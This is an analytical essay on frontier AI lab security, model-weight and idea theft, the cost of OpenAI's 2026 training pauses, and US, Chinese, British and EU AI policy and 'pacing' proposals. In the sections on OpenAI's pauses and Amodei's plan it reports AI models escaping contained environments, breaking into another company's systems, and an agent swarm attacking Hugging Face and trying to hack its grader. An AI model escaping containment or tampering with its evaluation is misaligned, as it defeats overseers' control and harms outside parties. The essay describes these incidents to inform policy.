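The reasoning on biological weapons has a gap, because the people who use a stolen model may not be the people who stole it. A state or a criminal syndicate could take the weights and then sell them, publish them or lose control of them, and a small terrorist group could then get the model without breaking into Google.

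The cyber threshold depends on defenders adapting quickly. Judging by the thousands of unrepaired flaws on Anthropic's ledger, they haven't so far. Google may still be right that level 4 security isn't worthwhile for hacking skills that open-weight models will match within months.

Google's argument about research acceleration gives a reason to doubt the earlier example's assumption that a thief would get the same speed-up from a stolen model as its owner. A thief with only the weights would benefit less, because they would lack the internal tools and workflows that help the owner's staff use the model. But the tools are code and documents spread across many employees' machines, so a thief who could reach the weights could probably take many of them too.

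METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the threshold no longer looks distant. If Google reached the same point, its framework would recommend security level 3. RAND designed that level to stop criminals and disloyal employees, so a state's routine operations could still get through.

Google also allows itself weaker security than it recommends if its protection matches what other companies give similar models. This is reasonable because securing a model does little to protect the public if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if several companies reason this way, each can cite the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its own. Stelling and colleagues found such comparisons in several companies' policies and warned that standards could weaken together.

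### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight. Most could also be used to steal model weights, but a few are useful mainly for stealing ideas. These include reading over someone's shoulder, filming a whiteboard, drawing a researcher out in conversation and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about people talking, and thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and careless staff.

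RAND's security level 2 already keeps model weights on servers and off laptops, which removes a class of attacks. Laboratories can't confine ideas this way, because their staff need them to do their jobs. Outsiders can also learn some ideas by watching a product, as they did with OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much stealing an insight would help a rival, but they put the gain from better methods at threefold a year. At that rate, a thief who learned everything a year early could do with about 100,000 chips what would otherwise take 300,000.

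Effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, or 3.9 doublings, of which better methods supply only 1.6. A year's worth of stolen methods therefore equals about five months of frontier progress. A single secret that halved the cost of training would equal about three months.

A five-month gain would cut a seven-month lead to two months, if the thief's methods really were a year out of date. Leading Chinese laboratories are probably less than a year behind, because they read the same papers and copy quickly, so they would gain less. The gain would also be temporary unless the thief kept stealing, because it would have worked out most of these methods anyway. The threefold estimate dates from before AI did much of the research, and faster research would make each secret worth more.

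The delay caused by secrecy grows over time. If secrecy slowed the leader's research by 10 percent, the leader would lose 1.2 months of progress every year. After a little over four years, it would have lost as much as the theft gave away, and rivals at home would have caught up long before then. This supports Brundage's view that companies shouldn't try to protect every idea. The calculation leaves out insights that make a model dangerous, because the harm from leaking those doesn't depend on anyone's lead.

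Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a company could guard its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Their experts mostly agreed about the drawbacks of strict secrecy but disagreed about whether its benefits outweighed them. Those who had worked in intelligence wanted shielded rooms and soundproofing, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were necessary.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

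Weak security has slowed OpenAI more visibly than any other laboratory. In August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. From 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet from environments meant to contain them, in one case breaking into another company's systems.

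In August, another reason for the slowdown was that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

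OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The two pauses add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have lost a little less than a quarter of METR's 3.6-month doubling time, leaving its models' time horizon about 15 percent shorter than it would have been. Smaller experiments continued, so the pauses alone probably set OpenAI back less than that. But the largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its August statement, and many other jobs couldn't restart until engineers had moved them to safer systems. These delays could easily have set OpenAI back more than the pauses did.

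OpenAI reported that its ongoing monitoring of what models do during training and testing uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the amount monitored. If that applied to all of OpenAI's compute, it would set the company back by less than a month of progress at the current rate, and the delay wouldn't grow. A 20 percent cut in how fast researchers work would set it back by 2.4 months every year. Laboratories should therefore prefer protections that use computing power to those that slow people down, unless computing power is the main limit on their progress.

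No laboratory is publicly known to have measured how much security slows its researchers. OpenAI's figures are among the most concrete available, but they cover interruptions and computing power, not the daily friction of compartments and permissions. OpenAI could measure that friction by putting some teams under stricter rules than others for a few months and comparing their progress. It already asks its staff how much compute they would trade for better coding agents, and could also ask what they would give up to avoid working in a compartment.

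Although none of these incidents involved a thief, many of the measures that contain a model also keep thieves from getting data out. Google DeepMind lists protection against a model copying itself as a benefit of securing weights. After the first incident, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A spy running code inside could have used the same weaknesses to send files out.

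Much of this delay came from doing the security work late, although people who favour speed could blame it on caution. OpenAI's earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run that used tools, so the company had to extend it and rebuild parts of its research systems while expensive work waited. It would have needed most of these protections anyway, and could have built them earlier without stopping so much work at once.

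Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic did, however, delay one of its own training runs in November. A company with fewer public incidents may be better protected, luckier or less likely to notice them.

### Who could make security cheaper

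Brundage mainly proposes sharing security research among AI companies. They run similar models on similar software, so one well-tested design for letting staff use and adjust a model without reaching its weights could help all of them, though each would have to adapt it to its own systems. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for such designs and for confidential computing, perhaps with tax credits for chip makers. Security tools can even make work easier, as single sign-on did for ordinary offices by letting people use one login for everything.

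Governments can also supply things that companies can't easily buy, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that laboratories may need official help at levels 4 and 5, for example with vetting. Shielded facilities can take years to build, so a company that might need them in 2029 should start planning now. A government that vets a laboratory's staff would probably want some say in hiring, which again raises Brundage's worry about foreign researchers.

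Common rules would reduce the competitive penalty, which Brundage thinks is the burden companies can least bear. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, cited the competitive disadvantage from the company's September pause as a reason for shared standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarised the argument as being that such standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI has an obvious interest in common rules, since it has already paid for many of these protections and its competitors would have to pay for them too.

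Google DeepMind has a similar condition for its highest security level. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace its research teams, but says the whole frontier industry would have to adopt it. If one company went ahead alone, the added security would slow it down, while a thief could steal from a less careful competitor. If the leading companies all moved to level 4 together, none would fall behind the others because of it, and a foreign laboratory trying to steal a frontier model would have no easy target among them.

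## How have governments weighed speed against security since 2022?

No leading laboratory wants to pay for strict security while its rivals don't, so several now ask governments for common rules. Since 2022, American officials have wanted the industry to be both fast and well protected, but they have changed their minds several times about which to favour when the two conflict.

### Sullivan and the largest possible lead

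Until 2022 the US government aimed to keep American chips only a couple of generations ahead of China's. Officials called this a "sliding scale", because the limit on what China could buy rose as American chips improved. Jake Sullivan abandoned this approach in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He argued that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depend on advanced chips. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear a rival down over time as well as deny it particular goods.

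Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. Under a sliding scale that keeps the buyer two generations behind, the buyer always has a quarter of the best available speed. If officials freeze the limit instead, the buyer's share falls to a sixteenth after two more generations and a sixty-fourth after four. Under a frozen limit, the gap therefore widens as the leader's chips improve, unless the buyer can make faster chips or get them elsewhere.

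The Commerce Department announced its chip controls on 7 October. They restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making such chips, according to the department's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Licences for Chinese-owned factories producing the more advanced chips faced a "presumption of denial", so officials would normally refuse them. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories. The department's stated reasons were weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In a briefing the following week, however, officials linked the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

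Sullivan gave the policy its best-known description in April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He said America would protect its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence", and that its controls would cover only technology that could tilt the military balance. He rejected Beijing's description of the controls as a "technology blockade".

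The small yard covered few products. But the same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a military planning tool, so nobody could maximise the military lead in chips without also holding back China's commercial AI. Beijing's complaint therefore had some substance, even if Sullivan's motives were what he said they were. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) also blurs the policy by defining the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, which sounds more like the sliding scale that he had dropped.

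The Biden administration was also trying to speed up American progress. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan put investing in science and recruiting foreign talent ahead of protecting technology, and he praised a new law that provided $52 billion for American chip research and manufacturing.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's last big decision was the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on the spread of American chips and models to countries other than China. It issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and didn't want the most important training to move offshore, where rivals might get at it. The rule therefore sorted buyers by how much the administration trusted them.

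| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Small orders, such as a university's | No licence needed up to about 1,700 chips |
| Companies from close allies that meet security standards | A share of their worldwide computing, probably hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Companies from most other countries that meet the same standards | 320,000 over two years |
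| Other buyers in those countries | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signs an agreement with Washington |

Frontier training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. With 50,000, a country could have served its hospitals and businesses but would have been near the bottom of the range for building a frontier model. Companies that wanted more chips had an incentive to improve their security.

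The rule also restricted sending the weights of advanced closed models to untrusted recipients and set security standards for storing them abroad, but it did not restrict open-weight models. An American company could therefore need permission to move a closed model to a foreign data centre while a competitor published a similar one for anyone to download. Treating the two kinds of model differently is consistent only if the rule's aim was to stop theft.

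The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, they warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips. They also promised a replacement rule, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that they didn't say when it would come or what it would contain. The withdrawal included the framework's controls on moving model weights, which the bureau's announcement doesn't mention.

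### The Action Plan and the return of the sliding scale

Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of it is about speed. Officials wanted quicker permits for data centres and less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws. They identified slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck, and called for a "try-first" culture. They also backed open-weight models because these could become the standard for foreign businesses and researchers, but left developers to decide whether to release them.

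The same plan also includes many security measures. It recommends checking the location of exported chips, placing export controls on the components of chip-making machines as well as the machines themselves, and using tariffs against allies that sell China what America won't. It would require federally funded scientists to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers. It also calls for the government to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, on the grounds that dangers in American models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Toner's adaptation buffer is based on the same idea.

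The plan has no procedure for a bad test result. If government testers found that an American company was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the plan would give them no power to stop it.

Trump kept the Diffusion Framework's aim but dropped its caps on foreign sales. His order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* set up a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, so that other countries would depend less on adversaries' technology.

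The rules on chip sales to China itself changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would grant them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get hooked on American technology. In December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25 percent. He excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and noted that American customers were already moving on to them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for chips like the H200 with case-by-case review.

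That reasoning is close to the sliding scale. China can buy older chips because America has newer ones, and the chips it can buy may improve as American chips do. But a rule based on chip generations doesn't account for how many chips China buys.

### Hegseth's "speed wins"

The strongest official case for speed came from the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", a term the strategy doesn't define.

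The War Department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and it will make this a main condition for buying AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, so a company can't add restrictions of its own. Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact. In a speech, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

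Hegseth is right that old models are a handicap. If the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a year-old model manages tasks about a tenth as long as the newest can. A department that took a year to approve each model would lose more than the entire American lead over China.

Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment is harder to accept, because the memo contains no estimate of either risk. The 30 days start at public release, after the company has done its own tests, so the department would rely heavily on those. Such tests do catch problems. Later that year, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged imperfect alignment to be worse than delay, and mistakes can do more harm with weapons than with a chatbot.

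In June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also favors speed but is more careful about testing. It replaced the AI memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, which Sullivan had introduced in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) as the country's first strategy for both harnessing AI's power and managing its risks. Trump's directive tells military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the best models "without delay". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to propose standard ways of testing them.

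Another part requires agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced models, including from distillation. The help includes threat intelligence, staff vetting and research on defences that companies couldn't develop alone. RAND expected laboratories to need much of this help against the most capable states. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest security can decline.

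The directive also bars suppliers from switching off or altering a system that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers if a company changes its mind, but it could also delay the withdrawal of a model found to have a serious flaw, since the supplier would need the government's approval first. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

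### Accusing China of distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Asia Times, he wrote in a memorandum to government departments that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but let foreign companies sell products that look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International quotes his warning that distillers can also strip out security protections.

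Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued the copies' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. On this argument, the copies lose value more because of the leader's defences than because of its pace. They could still do harm, because a second-rate model can take customers or help a criminal.

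The response was mild. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes commitments to share information with companies and coordinate defences. The Next Web reports that officials would also explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, and that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further by advancing a bill that would publish a list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them.

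### Who should test the most dangerous models?

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public started the administration's most open argument about speed. For weeks officials negotiated an order, supported by Anthropic and OpenAI, under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (PBS News, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026).

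*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes Trump's reversal to last-minute lobbying. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had attended briefings and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Press accounts say that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, though PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed this. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) instead attribute the delay to several chief executives being unable to attend the ceremony.

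Officials had also been quarrelling for other reasons. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, had suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already examined new models. The department wanted to stay in charge, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job.

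On 2 June, Trump signed a shorter order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the companies and the government will choose together. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Commerce is only consulted, so the intelligence agencies mostly won that argument. The section includes a clause, clearly meant for people who shared Sacks' fear, that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

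The rest of the order is about using the time gained. Trump gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and prioritize repairs. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures address the right bottlenecks, but a month of government access followed by the nine weeks that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview would total only about three months.

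The government intervened in releases even while it avoided rules. Kahn reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, a nearly equal model, without the same scrutiny. Sacks worried about an informal licensing system, and by May Anthropic was subject to one. Published criteria might have been faster for Anthropic and fairer among competitors.

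Many of Trump's own voters wanted stricter rules. In a poll of Republicans by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has a stake in the result, 79 percent favoured government testing of models before release and 87 percent favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also signed a letter that week asking for similar measures.

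### The September accord and the November chip rule

On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On 3 December the White House set deadlines for them, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

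This goes further than the arrangement Trump balked at in May, and the strongest American developers all share the burden. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are settled, and because signing was voluntary, a company can presumably stop complying.

The administration also closed a gap that had let Chinese laboratories use chips they couldn't import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

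Within a year, the administration opened a route for Nvidia to sell H200s to China and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips elsewhere. A possible defence is that Washington can inspect and tax a licensed sale but can hardly see who rents American chips in Malaysia. But an official who believed that chip sales make China dependent on America would have little reason to restrict the rentals. Congress may settle the matter, since in early December it was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

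### Beijing, London and Brussels

China controls the AI its public can use more tightly than America does, but it also releases more of its own AI openly. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Yet the government's AI Plus plan supports open-source development, and the leading laboratories publish weights that anyone abroad can modify. These rules mostly protect political order within China, so they do little to limit what a downloaded model can do.

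Open release also suits a laboratory that is months behind, because it gives away less than the leader would and gains users and outside help. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Kratsios' memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models. That is a plausible description of Washington's mood, but it doesn't address the evidence about fake accounts.

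Beijing has also chosen security over speed to reduce its dependence on America. In July 2025, just as Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain supposed security flaws in the chip. They later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, which helped domestic chip makers at the expense of laboratories short of compute. In October China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chip-making equipment needs. After Trump and Xi met, it suspended the controls for a year. American officials who favour chip controls have to consider that China can restrict supplies too.

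Britain can't match American or Chinese spending on frontier models, so it has concentrated on testing them. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, while the government promoted AI adoption. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham wants international principles first. The compact would have to satisfy America and China, which both belong to the G20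 and have the most to lose from it.

The European Union legislated first and has since delayed some of its rules. Its AI Act would have imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that firms needed simpler rules to compete. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, a harm that was already happening, from 2 December 2026. The Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity, which makes protecting those models' weights a legal duty in the EU.

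### Does talk of a race distort policy?

Trump postponed the May order because of China, although its main purpose was to help defend American networks against anyone with a model like Mythos. Critics of the race framing have warned about decisions like this for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes each country see the other's precautions as threats. Hegseth's memo is close to what they feared, since he went straight from the existence of a race to the conclusion that speed wins.

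Even if companies had waited the full 90 days before every release, the postponed order would have shortened the seven-month American lead by much less than three months. Customers would have received each model three months late, but the laboratories could have kept training the next one, and foreign companies would have had to wait three months longer to distil the delayed model. The lead would still have shrunk somewhat, because the delay would have reduced the revenue that pays for chips. Sacks' worry about later presidents is a better objection, because it is about power over the industry and doesn't depend on any race.

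Defenders of the race framing usually reply that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Chinese laboratories have spent heavily on extracting what they can from American models, and NSPM-11 asserts that competitors use autonomous technology in their armed forces with little regard for human oversight. In his 2026 essay, Sullivan blames earlier American complacency on the belief that China was running the same race a few steps behind and that the American lead would more or less sustain itself. He also complains that Washington lacks a clear definition of success. Critics of the race framing could agree, because a government that hasn't said what it wants to win can justify almost any measure as a way of winning.

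Sullivan's approach, described in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, is to "compete like hell" while using constant diplomacy to keep the rivalry from becoming a conflict. He thinks this could keep working even with very powerful AI, though he jokes about how optimistic that sounds. In November 2024, after two years of chip controls, the Biden administration's use of this approach produced an agreement with Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to slow anything down to make that promise, so it is weak evidence that they could agree to slow down.

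## Would slowing down give the lead away?

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down later, since every company and country is under pressure not to be the first to slow down. They didn't want anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

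"Pacing" means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed so that safety and security can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a pause, which stops progress and may restart it from a worse position. Under pacing, developers could speed up again whenever institutions were coping well. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. That matters for the American lead, because a cap on computing power would affect China quite differently from a delayed release.

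### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development over the summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents then, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

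His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
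- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. But he limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed by more than their lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also wants tighter controls on chips, less remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, though slowing down would use up some of it.

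Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal. But agreeing in public is easier than slowing down first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites a clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, under which it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

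### Six weeks in November

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the pace of the frontier and limit how fast AI can improve itself. To regulate the pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei didn't say where the thresholds should be.

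Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial, since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to ruin the company. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

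The training delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponement as a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A late training run holds up only part of a laboratory's work, since smaller experiments continue and researchers can keep using existing models.

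The other speed limit works a little better. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Each wait slows progress only a little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model requires another one.

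In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. If Anthropic needed six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous point, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

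These criticisms also weaken the claim that Anthropic is handing the lead to China. If a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, it can't set American capabilities back by much more than that. Anthropic could lose customers, but it would lose more of them to OpenAI or Google than to a Chinese laboratory.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump rejected the September proposal. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called efforts to get his administration to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse America. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already warned that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that Bessent thought even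 America's large defence budget would fail to protect it. David Sacks had earlier said that with so short a lead, every month counts.

There is a serious argument that slowing down would give the lead away, because Washington can slow only the companies it governs. If AI becomes the main source of military and economic power, a country that falls behind might never recover, whereas a country that rushes might still avoid an accident. A slowdown would also do harm even if China did nothing. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so with each year of delay, many people would die of diseases that AI could have cured. In discussing Sacks' reply to the essay, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* covered the cancer cures that might be lost to an 18-month pause and whether product liability could keep companies careful instead. Amodei wants both liability and regulation,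 and doesn't think either is enough alone.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. Beijing didn't treat the plan as a gift. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. It is right about the measures, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wants to help Beijing.

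Other critics ask what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but argues that different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics and factory use. A lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons with a cyberattack, and a slightly better chatbot doesn't do that. Trump's slogan doesn't specify how large an advantage would have to be, or how long it would have to last, to count as winning.

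Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that powerful AI will obey governments while warning elsewhere that it may not. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, if they didn't, China could use it to dominate democracies. But an American project could lose control too, and that would make winning the race worthless.

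A large lead might also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. If that danger is real, it is a reason to slow down, and Bessent's warning that everything depends on the race makes the danger worse.

Bessent later sounded less absolute. In October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and greater cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

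### What a lead in chips allows

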